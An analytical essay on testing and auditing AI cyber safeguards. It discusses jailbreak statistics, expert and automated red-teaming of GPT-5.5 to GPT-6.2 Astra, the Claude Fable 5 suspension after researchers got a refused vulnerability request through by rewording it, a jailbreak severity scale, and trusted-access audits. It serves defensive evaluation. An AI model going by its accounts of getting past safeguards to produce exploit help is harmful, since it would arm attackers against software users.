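### What zero failures in 300 tries shows

Suppose the safeguards stop every forbidden request in a test. The failure rate might be zero, or the tester might have been lucky. If each try fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n tries is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this chance to 5%:

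(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, which is the upper bound on the failure rate at 95% confidence. After 300 clean tries the bound is about 1%, and a bound of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean tries.

The calculation assumes that the tries are independent and that they resemble the requests the tester cares about. Both assumptions may be roughly true for a careless user who asks plainly for malware. They fail for an attacker who adapts, because this attacker uses previous refusals to choose each new request and looks for the rare ones that work, rather than sampling at random.

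For example, suppose that a forbidden request has a million possible phrasings and ten of them get past the safeguards. A tester who tries 300 at random has a 99.7% chance of finding none. The tester then correctly concludes that the failure rate is below 1% (it is 0.001%). But if an attacker can tell from the refusals which phrasings come closer, they might find one of the ten in an afternoon and can then reuse it every time. The tester's bound applies to phrasings chosen at random, so it doesn't limit the success of an attacker who searches for one that works.

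OpenAI tests its models against attacker models that change strategy during the conversation in response to the tested model's answers. A model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts. This is a better measure than an average refusal rate, and OpenAI says that Astra improved on earlier models. The test still covers only the strategies available to those attacker models.

### What "no universal jailbreak found" shows

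Expert teams search for a universal jailbreak and record how long it takes. The jailbreak should also leave the model able to do the work, because an attacker gains little from a model that answers badly.

If the team finds no universal jailbreak, the result shows only that these people did not find one in the time they had, with the access they had and by the definition they used. OpenAI considers it likely that some universal jailbreaks exist for any model of this kind, and it aims to make them hard to find.

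OpenAI hired four private red-teaming organisations to test GPT-6 Astra, and none found a cyber jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. Even if we treat the four as independent samples from a large pool of similar teams, this result is compatible at the 95% level with a success rate of up to 53% per team, because four teams with that success rate would all fail about 5% of the time. The teams had all worked with OpenAI over several launches, so they may well share habits, which would make the evidence weaker still. OpenAI's own searches did find additional jailbreaks that produced help with exploit development, and OpenAI says it has implemented mitigations for them.

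The time it takes to jailbreak a model is more informative than whether it can be jailbroken. Davies (2025), an AISI researcher, reported in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that every leading system AISI had tested remained vulnerable, but that the time needed to jailbreak some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content, so a strong result in one field doesn't guarantee a strong result in another. Davies also found that a model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks, so developers apparently have to do specific work to make a model resistant.

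The recorded hours don't include the testers' years of practice, and testers often have better information than an ordinary attacker. A novice would need longer to develop a jailbreak from scratch, but might need only minutes to use one received from someone else.

### Expert tests from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra

In spring 2026, AISI tested the cyber safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak that produced forbidden content for every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including in longer exchanges where the model acted as an agent. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the jailbreak took six hours to develop.

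OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. The test showed that the earlier safeguards failed, but AISI could not verify how effective the final version was because the version it received had a configuration problem. A tester can avoid this by reserving time for a second test on the exact configuration customers will use.

AISI tested GPT-5.6's safeguards in several rounds, and between rounds OpenAI strengthened them in response to the jailbreaks AISI reported. The testers could read OpenAI's exact policy and the safety reasoner's written reasoning, and they received immediate feedback from the classifiers. In every round up to the system card's publication in July 2026, they found universal cyber jailbreaks, often within hours. Some allowed long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and the jailbroken model appeared to keep its abilities on public hacking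 benchmarks.

OpenAI worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks before launch, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones. Because AISI had information that real attackers lack, I don't give this expectation more weight than the fixes. The result shows that the safeguards could not withstand well-informed experts, but how long an outsider would need to get past them remains uncertain.

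The private red-teaming organisations began testing GPT-5.6 on 3 June 2026 and continued for more than a month. They also had access to the safety reasoner's reasoning and live feedback from the classifiers. OpenAI says that before launch it mitigated everything they found.

GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the prompts in OpenAI's fixed cyber jailbreak set (95% confidence interval 88.4% to 94.4%), while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The gap somewhat overstates Astra's improvement because OpenAI had instructed attacker models to write prompts that would defeat earlier GPT models. To check that Astra had not just learned to recognise particular attackers, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker model that it had not used in Astra's training. The confidence interval accounts only for random variation among prompts like these, so a new kind of attack could produce a result well outside it.

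OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found jailbreak resistance had worsened and partly mitigated the problem by adjusting both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests. Astra's 91.5% therefore cannot serve as an estimate for GPT-6.2 Astra, despite the similar names.

Testers can use Anthropic's account of the Fable 5 classifiers to write test requests, but not to estimate how often the classifiers fail, because it gives no miss rate, false positive rate or time to a jailbreak.

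### How the testing methods differ

The published tests of GPT-5.6 Sol show how much the choice of method affects the result.

| Test | Safeguards tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber requests drawn from real use | Trained refusal | Safety score of 0.981 out of 1 |
| Fixed set of jailbreak prompts | Trained refusal | Refused 59% |
| Difficult high-risk examples | Monitoring system | Flagged 80.6% |
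| Best universal jailbreak from automated search | Whole system | 10% of tasks succeeded before further fixes, 0% after |
| AISI's expert red-teaming | Whole system | Universal jailbreaks in every round, often within hours |

These numbers are on different scales, but the top row alone would give a very different impression of the model than the bottom row alone.

Fixed question sets are inexpensive to run and repeatable, so they are good for comparing two versions of a model or checking that a fix for an old jailbreak still works. OpenAI reran earlier jailbreaks on Astra and found no material decline, and systematic variations of known attacks produced no successful exploits on its benchmark. But a developer can train a model on similar prompts, and the set becomes less representative as attackers change their methods. Sets of single requests also miss harmful work that a user spreads over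 several sessions.

Automated attacks can search far more widely. OpenAI used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on Nvidia A100 GPUs to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. At an assumed price of $1 per GPU-hour, the whole search would cost over $700,000, which is not the price of a single jailbreak.

OpenAI used CyberGym, a collection of cybersecurity tasks for AI agents, to test the best jailbreak it had found. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's abilities. With the safeguards on, the jailbreak succeeded on 10% of the tasks, and after further mitigations it succeeded on none. That last result applies only to this jailbreak, and AISI's experts found others.

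For Astra, one measured part of the automated search used about 200,000 GPU-hours. That figure leaves out the computing used by the attacker models, and OpenAI says its methods have become more efficient, so the figure does not show that OpenAI searched less hard than before. An automated search can still miss an approach that its designers did not think of, and attackers can automate too. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

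Expert red-teaming comes closest to simulating a determined attacker. People can notice something odd, change their plan and combine weaknesses that an automated search treats separately. But red-teaming is expensive and hard to repeat, and the results depend heavily on who takes part. If one team takes six hours to get past one model's safeguards and another team takes twelve hours with the next model, the safeguards may have improved or the second team may have been slower. To compare two models, a tester would ideally give the same team the same access and the same definition of success for both, though the team will have learned something from testing the first.

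Bug bounties, such as Anthropic's HackerOne programme for Fable 5, bring in people the developer would not have thought to hire, and they can run for as long as the model is available. A valid report proves that a failure exists, though the developer still has to judge how serious it is. A lack of reports is only weak evidence that the safeguards work. Perhaps nobody found a jailbreak, but it is also possible that few people looked, or that those who found one expected criminals to pay more than the company would.

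A bounty would provide better evidence if the developer registered participants before they started and asked them to log their hours. The developer could then report, for example, that 200 people spent 3,000 hours and found two universal jailbreaks. The report would still omit any discovery that someone kept secret, but it would show how much effort went into the search.

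## Judging a reported bypass: the Claude Fable 5 suspension

When a tester reports a bypass, the developer would usually prefer to call it minor, and the tester may want credit for something more serious. In June 2026, a disagreement of this kind took Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 offline for almost three weeks. A filter can fail without giving an attacker any useful help, and much of the dispute came from confusing whether the filter had failed with whether the failure would help an attacker.

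### From release to return

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work. Fable 5's safeguards were therefore the main thing keeping Mythos 5's hacking abilities from the public.

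On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called US officials about a report in which Amazon researchers had got past those safeguards. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* adds that Amazon had reportedly shown its findings to Anthropic first.

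Officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 5:21 p.m. the company received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users.

Over the next two weeks Anthropic reviewed the report with the government and Amazon and trained a new classifier to block the reported technique. The government let some US organisations regain access to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

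### Could weaker models do the same?

Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then checked whether less capable models could produce the same results. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) names the models below, though its list for the vulnerabilities is incomplete.

| Model | Could identify the same vulnerabilities | Could produce the same exploit demonstration |
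|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Not named | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Not named | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Not named | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Not named | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | Not named | Yes |

Five of the eight models are Anthropic's own, but OpenAI's models and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, also matched Fable 5. If only Anthropic's models had matched it, the argument would have been rather circular, because a company could make any bypass look minor if it had already released capable models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that other public models could find the flaws without any bypass. An attacker who wanted these particular results would have gained essentially nothing by getting them from Fable 5.

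This comparison is good evidence about the harm from what Amazon's researchers obtained, but much weaker evidence about the harm the same technique could have done on a harder target. Anthropic described the flaws it had seen in a demonstration as minor and previously known, and a weak model may recognise a known flaw from its training data. Anthropic also ran the comparison itself and did not publish how many attempts each model needed or how many false alarms each raised. A model that flags 200 suspicious lines, three of which are real flaws, has in a sense found those flaws, but an expert still has to work out which three are real.

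A better test would use tasks that Mythos 5 can do and other widely available models cannot. The evaluator would run them on Mythos 5, on the best of the other models, and on Fable 5 with the bypass. If *M*, *W* and *F* are the respective success rates, the share of Mythos 5's advantage that the bypass releases is

g = (F − W) / (M − W)

Suppose Mythos 5 solves 80 of 100 tasks and the best other model solves 20. If Fable 5 with the bypass solves 23, then *g* is 5% and the bypass is minor. If it solves 74, then *g* is 90% and the public has roughly the equivalent of Mythos 5. Amazon's exploit demonstration can't distinguish these cases. Every model Anthropic tried could produce the exploit, and if Mythos 5 could too, the formula gives zero divided by zero.

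Anthropic wrote that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities". That conclusion is justified for the outputs in the report, but extending it to the technique itself would require testing it on harder tasks.

### Whether the filter worked as intended

The comparison with weaker models also doesn't show whether Fable 5's classifiers worked. If a classifier lets through a request it should have blocked, that is an error, even if the user could have got the answer elsewhere.

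Anthropic's own account includes a mistake of this kind. The company said on 30 June that the technique had unlocked a behaviour in the safety margin, which the classifiers normally block even though it is unlikely to be dangerous. On 12 June its officials had told the administration that the bypass did not demonstrate a flaw in Fable 5's safety systems. The two statements are consistent only if failing to block a behaviour in the safety margin doesn't count as a flaw.

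The exploit demonstration is harder to place in the margin. Under the four categories that Anthropic published in July, finding a flaw that other models can also find is low-risk dual use. Developing exploits is high-risk dual use, with no exception for exploits that weaker models can write. In the same document, Anthropic wrote that it blocks "the automatic generation of exploits". Read strictly, this means the safeguards failed to block something in a category that Anthropic wants to block completely. The company could reply that it published the categories after the event, or that a short demonstration isn't what it means by exploit development. Before testing, an evaluator should get written confirmation of whether a short demonstration counts as exploit development.

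Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's request and said Anthropic was not paying for her opinion. Willison (2026) quotes Moussouris telling *The Atlantic* that the researchers had asked Fable 5 to help find and patch bugs in deliberately insecure code. The model refused a direct request but complied with a reworded one, and some manual steps followed. Moussouris called this "the model working as intended".

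That may be right about the answer, since repairing code is defensive work. But the two requests were for much the same work, so either the refusal or the answer was a mistake. Fable 5 responded differently depending on the wording, as other models did in the test by Linder and colleagues.

Moussouris also told Axios that all AI models need to be able to help defenders "in exactly this way". This is an objection to the whole idea of sorting requests so finely. A filter that stops an attacker from finding a flaw also stops the defender who would have fixed it. I find this convincing for vulnerability finding and less so for exploits, because a defender can often repair a flaw without a working attack. (Not always: some want proof that a flaw is real before they spend time on it.)

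*The Once and Future Fable 3*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, goes further and denies that there was any jailbreak. But it also argues that the White House needs the power to have a model like Fable 5 taken offline.

### What the government was worried about

The directive gave no details of the security concern, so the public case comes mostly from what officials and their allies told the press. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, gave the fullest version. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises it. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had got past the guardrails between the consumer model and Mythos's unrestricted cyber capabilities. He said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and Amodei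 declined. Sacks argued that a bypass of the barrier around a cyberweapon is almost certainly serious.

A source close to Anthropic disputed part of this, telling Axios (*They screwed us*, 2026) that the company had not refused to resolve the issue.

Sacks judged the bypass by the capabilities that the safeguards were meant to restrict, while Anthropic judged it by the outputs actually obtained with it. An administration official reasoned as Sacks did, telling Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not reach the bar Mythos had set. The results from GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 don't refute this view, but to support it, the government would need evidence that the bypass gave access to a capability those models lack.

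The National Security Agency (NSA) may have such evidence. Officials said it had also found ways to disable Fable 5's guardrails, according to AInauten's *The White House Wants Anthropic to Block All Jailbreaks*. If NSA testers got the model to do things that only Mythos 5 can do, Anthropic's comparison doesn't apply, because it covered only the Amazon report. If they only got more help with routine bug fixing, the NSA's finding adds little. Officials also reportedly wanted proof that nobody could bypass the guardrails before they would allow the model back. They seem to have accepted less, since Anthropic still said on the day they lifted the controls that full resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible.

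The administration had other complaints about Anthropic. A couple of weeks earlier, it had threatened the company with export controls after learning that a foreign entity with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had revoked that access without needing the threat. Officials also accused Anthropic of failing to honour a recent executive order on cybersecurity. It is unclear how much the Amazon report influenced the decision, so the suspension is poor evidence of how severe the bypass was.

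Anthropic objected that a general standard of recalling models over one narrow bypass would stop nearly all new releases. It said that outside and internal testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. However, *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites Anthropic's own safety document for the model, in which Anthropic reported that AISI had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Both statements can be true if the jailbreak worked on too few kinds of request to count as universal, but a bypass that works on long agent tasks could still be serious.

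### What the new classifier changed

Anthropic says that the new classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The figure covers only that technique, so it doesn't measure how often Fable 5 blocks forbidden cyber requests in general or how well it would resist an unreported technique. Developers should expect a classifier trained on a known bypass to do well against it.

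The change probably had very little effect on harm. When the classifier blocks a request, the system notifies the user and sends the request to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic had found that Opus 4.8, among other models, could identify the same vulnerabilities and produce the same demonstration, so someone who tried Amazon's technique after 1 July might well have got the same help from it. The change brought Fable 5's behaviour closer to its specification, but it also made the model flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

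The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested the safeguards before and after the change. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agree both versions are "extraordinarily strong". CAISI had access that most outsiders lack, and its department had imposed the controls, so its agreement is some evidence that the safeguards are strong. But the wording is Anthropic's and comes without a failure rate. Praise for the earlier version is also compatible with the Amazon report, because strong safeguards can still have a narrow weakness.

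In July, FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI safeguards, measured how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that jailbreaking Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300, while the safeguards on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the test. Because FAR.AI tested all four models under identical conditions, this is better evidence of Fable 5's relative strength than anything Anthropic said during the dispute. But FAR.AI tested Fable 5 with the new classifier, so the result can't show how the June version would have done.

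### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic concluded from the episode that developers and governments had no agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak is. In July it published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Its five levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it.

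An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What raises the score | What gives a low score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Output at the level of a domain expert, or a large speed-up for experts | Existing tools already do the same |
| Breadth | The technique works on many targets or kinds of attack | It works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponisation | It works in one or two tries, without much skill at using language models | It takes skilled prompting and many retries |
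| Discoverability | The technique is public or very easy to find | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

The first and third axes are easy to confuse. Capability gain concerns skill in hacking, and ease of weaponisation concerns skill in handling the AI model. A jailbreak that requires a very experienced prompter but produces results that impress a professional hacker scores high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponisation.

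The assessor adds the four scores to get an initial level, except that a score of zero for capability gain ends the scoring at CJS-0:

- if G = 0, the initial level is 0
- if G > 0, the initial level depends on G + B + E + D

where the letters stand for the axes in the order of the table. The initial level is a floor. An assessor may raise it if, for example, the jailbreak has produced a dangerous new flaw in widely used software, if no fix is likely soon, or if the technique becomes worse in combination with another one. Nobody may lower it.

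On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon bypass has a capability gain of zero and is therefore CJS-0, so the assessor doesn't score it on the other axes. It might have scored fairly high on those. Rewording a request takes little skill, and if several of the companies that called officials within three days of the release had found the same technique, it can't have been very hard to discover. If the test on harder tasks had shown *g* to be 90%, capability gain would be near the top of its range and the other scores would count as well, so the same bypass could land in one of the highest bands. The rating depends almost entirely on a measurement that Anthropic's published comparison doesn't include.

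### When the comparison models improve

Anthropic uses Log4Shell to show how a jailbreak's rating can change over time even when the model does the same thing. Log4Shell, a flaw in very widely used logging software, became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had discovered it then, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious. If a jailbroken model finds it today, the capability gain and the level are both zero, because the flaw is well known and every scanner detects it.

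The CJS scale rates how much an attacker gains from one more way of finding a software flaw, whereas security professionals usually rate the flaw itself. The best-known system, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), rates how bad a flaw is on a system that still has it. It gives Log4Shell a base score of 10 out of 10, and that score doesn't fall when scanners learn to detect the flaw.

The CJS approach seems right for a developer deciding which report to deal with first, but it is a bad way to track a filter's quality over the years. Suppose a filter misses the same 5% of exploit requests in 2026 and 2027, while open-weight models catch up with the model it protects. The severity of each miss would fall, perhaps to zero, and a chart of average CJS levels would show steady improvement even though the filter had not changed. The evaluator should publish the miss rate separately, and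 give every CJS level with its date and the list of comparison models.

The rule against lowering a score doesn't prevent this. It stops a developer from arguing for a lower level after adding up the scores, but the developer can still argue for a lower capability gain beforehand by choosing stronger comparison models. The Log4Shell example also implies that a later assessment can start from a lower floor. The draft sets no schedule for reassessment, which matters most for a bypass that remains unfixed.

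It is also unclear which tools belong in the comparison. The draft mentions scanners, public exploit frameworks and comparable publicly deployed resources, which may or may not include a rival company's model that an attacker can jailbreak for $300. Counting that model would lower the severity score of bypasses at every other company because of one company's weak defenses, but excluding it would overstate what an attacker gains. I would count it, since attackers will certainly take it into account, but also record the score without it.

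### Who assigns the score

Anthropic says it will use the scale to decide how quickly to respond to a jailbreak. For the most severe ones, it promises to start work on preliminary mitigations as soon as it has confirmed the severity, and it is setting up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. But Anthropic would be judging the severity of a failure in its own product. The draft invites comments on the scale but gives people who report jailbreaks no way to appeal the level assigned.

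This is a practical problem for testers. Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI and has contacts at many developers, and his co-authors write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* that developers listen to reports but dispute their severity, set their own timetables for fixes and don't guarantee to act. With a shared scale, testers and developers would at least have to say which axis they disagree about. In the Fable 5 dispute, that axis would have been capability gain, and the two sides could have settled much of the disagreement by agreeing on a set of hard tasks.

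CNAS proposes that CAISI and the NSA assess reported jailbreaks. They would receive the reports, reproduce each jailbreak and its variants, test it on models from across the industry and then judge its severity. This would remove the developer's conflict of interest, but the government was itself a party to the dispute in June, and an agency might find it awkward to rate a bypass CJS-0 after a minister in the same administration has called it a threat.

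CNAS also proposes different axes: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Universality and diffusion are close to Anthropic's breadth and discoverability, and unlocks covers how dangerous the released content is. Depth, which has no exact equivalent on the CJS scale, measures whether the jailbreak keeps working after a single answer, through a long conversation or an agent's work over many steps. This is a valuable addition for autonomous hacking, because a bypass that fails after one reply is of limited use to someone who wants an agent to work through a network for fifteen hours.

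In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed its own system for rating jailbreaks, modelled on CVSS. It grades them by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). Outsiders could compare ratings from several companies if those companies adopted the same system, used the same comparison models and let someone else repeat the scoring.

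## Checking who is given fewer restrictions

A criminal who gets trusted access under a false identity has little need for a jailbreak, because the developer has already relaxed the safeguards. Verifiers therefore have to check the filters and also who holds an approval, what it allows and whether it ends when it should.

Some approvals unlock far more capability than others. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares how often the company's models complete advanced requests, such as chaining exploits together or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue, which removes the separate filters around Sol but leaves Sol's own refusals in place. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained for security work that requires Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. For this kind of work, a wrongly granted Red approval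 does far more damage than a wrongly granted Blue one, so an auditor with limited time should check Red approvals first.

### From a list of partners to an application form

Trusted access began with companies the developer chose. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing and gave companies such as Amazon, Apple and Microsoft early access to Claude Mythos Preview, according to Nolan's *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* (2026). In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic expands AI security program to shield critical infrastructure* (2026).

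The Cyber Verification Program also started in April, but security professionals could apply for it themselves. At first it had a single level of access and excluded the Mythos models. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced the present three tiers on 6 October, all of which include Mythos. Glasswing members move to the highest tier, and Anthropic does not require them to apply again for current models. An auditor should therefore ask what Anthropic checked when these members first joined, since they may never have gone through the October application.

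OpenAI took a similar approach with its programme Trusted Access for Cyber. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, dates OpenAI's post on the programme to 14 April. The programme later supplied the access rules for Daybreak, and on 10 August OpenAI divided it into Blue and Red.

### From application to use

When a penetration testing firm wants Anthropic's Red Team Access, an administrator applies once for the whole firm, giving its legal name, address and registration number, and proof of the administrator's own identity. The firm must also show that it does penetration testing, for example with a recognised testing accreditation or a recent credit in the public CVE catalogue for finding a software vulnerability. A smaller firm with no such proof can instead show a registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a redacted report or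 client reference from the past year.

The target time for a decision is two weeks, compared with two days for Defense Access. After approval, the administrator assigns the access to a workspace, a part of the account with its own users. With OpenAI's Daybreak, an administrator likewise enables access for chosen users or projects.

| Approval | Who may apply | Work it covers | Main security controls |
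|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming reported flaws | Multi-factor login; access keys replaced every seven days |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Phishing-resistant login, company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing traffic, background checks |
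| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | As for Red Team Access, plus single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Malware analysis, incident response, checking fixes | Physical security key for individuals; separate procedure for organisations |
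| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced security assessments, vulnerability research | Separate procedure for organisations; approved network addresses for GPT-6 Cyber |

Anthropic tightens Defense Access on 15 December 2026, when it will require phishing-resistant login and stop accepting long-lived keys.

Anthropic's three tiers all give access to the same Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, and the tier determines how much the safeguards block. At OpenAI, the approval also determines which models a user can access. Blue users get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but GPT-5.6 Cyber requires Red, and GPT-6 Cyber requires Red and a further approval. GPT-6 Astra completed 92% of exploit demonstrations under Blue, but that rate now applies only to Blue users in an organisation that also holds Red. Other Blue users get Astra's standard safeguards, so an auditor who records only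 "Blue" cannot tell how Astra will behave.

Some acts stay forbidden at every level. Anthropic's list includes mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with stated malicious intent. The ban on stated malicious intent mostly stops people who state their plans, and Linder and colleagues found the same of ordinary refusals. OpenAI keeps its ban on unauthorised testing and forbids customers to resell Daybreak or pass it on.

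### Auditing the approvals

The auditor needs the full list of approved accounts and should draw two samples from it. A random sample estimates how common bad approvals are, but often misses them when they are rare. If a developer has approved 5,000 organisations and ten are fronts for criminals, a random sample of 300 includes at least one of the ten only about 46% of the time. The second sample should therefore concentrate on risky accounts, such as those held by new firms with the highest access or those whose use rose sharply after approval. The auditor has to report the two error rates separately, because the second does not estimate the error rate across all approved accounts.

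For each account, the auditor then confirms the applicant's identity and stated work through sources the applicant did not supply. The auditor might ask the certification body about a certificate, or call the head of the testing team through the company's switchboard. The auditor also compares the application with how the account is used. If a firm said it would test its own payment system but its requests concern hospital networks, someone should ask the firm why.

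Verification has gone wrong at least once. OpenAI found a technical fault in its checks, removed Daybreak Blue from the affected individual accounts and apologised. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, a post on OpenAI's forum, one user describes losing access after more than a month, applying again and failing the new check. OpenAI was wrong either to approve this user originally or to refuse them later. The post doesn't include enough information to determine which, but an auditor with access to the user's file could find out.

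The auditor should next check that access stays with the named users and projects. Anthropic allows only members of the team named in the application to use Red Team Access, so the auditor can compare that team with the current users and the firm's staff list. The auditor should also send the same harmless test request from an approved user, from a colleague without approval and from a project where the access is turned off. A good test is to request an exploit against a deliberately insecure training program, because the ordinary safeguards should block it and it would harm nobody if they didn't. If all three requests get the same answer, the limits are not being enforced.

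Use on behalf of outsiders is harder to spot, and much of it may be honest. Testing firms attack their clients' systems with consent, but Red Team Access covers only a firm's own systems. Work for clients requires a separate approval for each service, so a firm that misses this rule will break it in the course of its ordinary work. The auditor can look for client names, reports in other companies' formats or target systems that the firm doesn't own, and then ask to see the approval. OpenAI sends firms that want to serve customers to a separate partner programme.

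To test withdrawal, the developer cancels a test account's approval while the auditor keeps sending the same request by every available route, including the app, an access key, a linked cloud account and an agent that is already running. OpenAI says changes to a project's access can take about 15 minutes to apply. That is about 5% of the time GPT-6.2 Astra took in its fastest run through the Zero Energy range, so the delay is tolerable. An agent that keeps its old permissions until it finishes would be a much more serious failure. Anthropic warns that changes on Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, can take "some time" to reach the account, so the auditor should time that route too.

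Finally, the auditor submits false applications. These need the developer's written consent, because they would otherwise be fraud. A senior manager knows about the test, but the staff who review applications do not. The auditor might use a real company with an invented testing team, or a genuine team whose stated purpose doesn't fit its business. Nobody should forge government documents or impersonate anyone without their consent. The developer cancels any access as soon as it has recorded the result.

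If reviewers approve 3 of 20 false applications, the measured error rate is 15%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 38%. As with jailbreaks, repeated attempts matter, because Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days. The audit should include repeat applications and record whether reviewers link them to the earlier ones.

### Where the rules depend on trust

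Many of the required controls rest on attestation, meaning the customer declares that they are in place. Software enforces a few of Anthropic's controls. For instance, a workspace with the wrong key settings stays inactive, and an organisation that exceeds its user limit loses its less restricted access in every workspace until it is back within the limit. But Anthropic asks applicants to attest to background checks and company-controlled devices, and these attestations can be mistaken or dishonest. In-house red teams also confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves every test in advance. This is a promise about future tests, so one review of the organisation can't establish whether later targets will be legitimate.

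Checks on individuals and checks on organisations fail in different ways. An individual applying to Anthropic shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. This is decent evidence of the person's identity but hardly any evidence of their intentions. When an organisation applies, the developer checks the company and the person applying, and an administrator then decides who else gets access. On Anthropic's Team plans, Defense Access automatically covers every user. Mistakenly approving one organisation can therefore give access to dozens of people the developer has not checked, although the company's managers may notice misuse that a lone individual could hide.

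Managed services add another party, the security firm's customer. The firm's staff use the model, and the customer receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that risk is highest when users can steer the model directly and much lower when they receive a specific output such as a patch. This is convincing for patches but less so for a report that lists a network's exploitable weaknesses, which an intruder would also want. Preventing misuse of such a report then depends on whether the security firm checks that its customer owns the network. An auditor should include some of the firm's customers in the sample, and could ask a test customer to order an assessment of a system it has no right to test.

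OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which partners such as Accenture and CrowdStrike keep access to the model themselves and serve their own customers. It lists identity verification, defined testing scopes and human oversight as safeguards that "can" apply, depending on the work, so the auditor has to find out which apply in each case.

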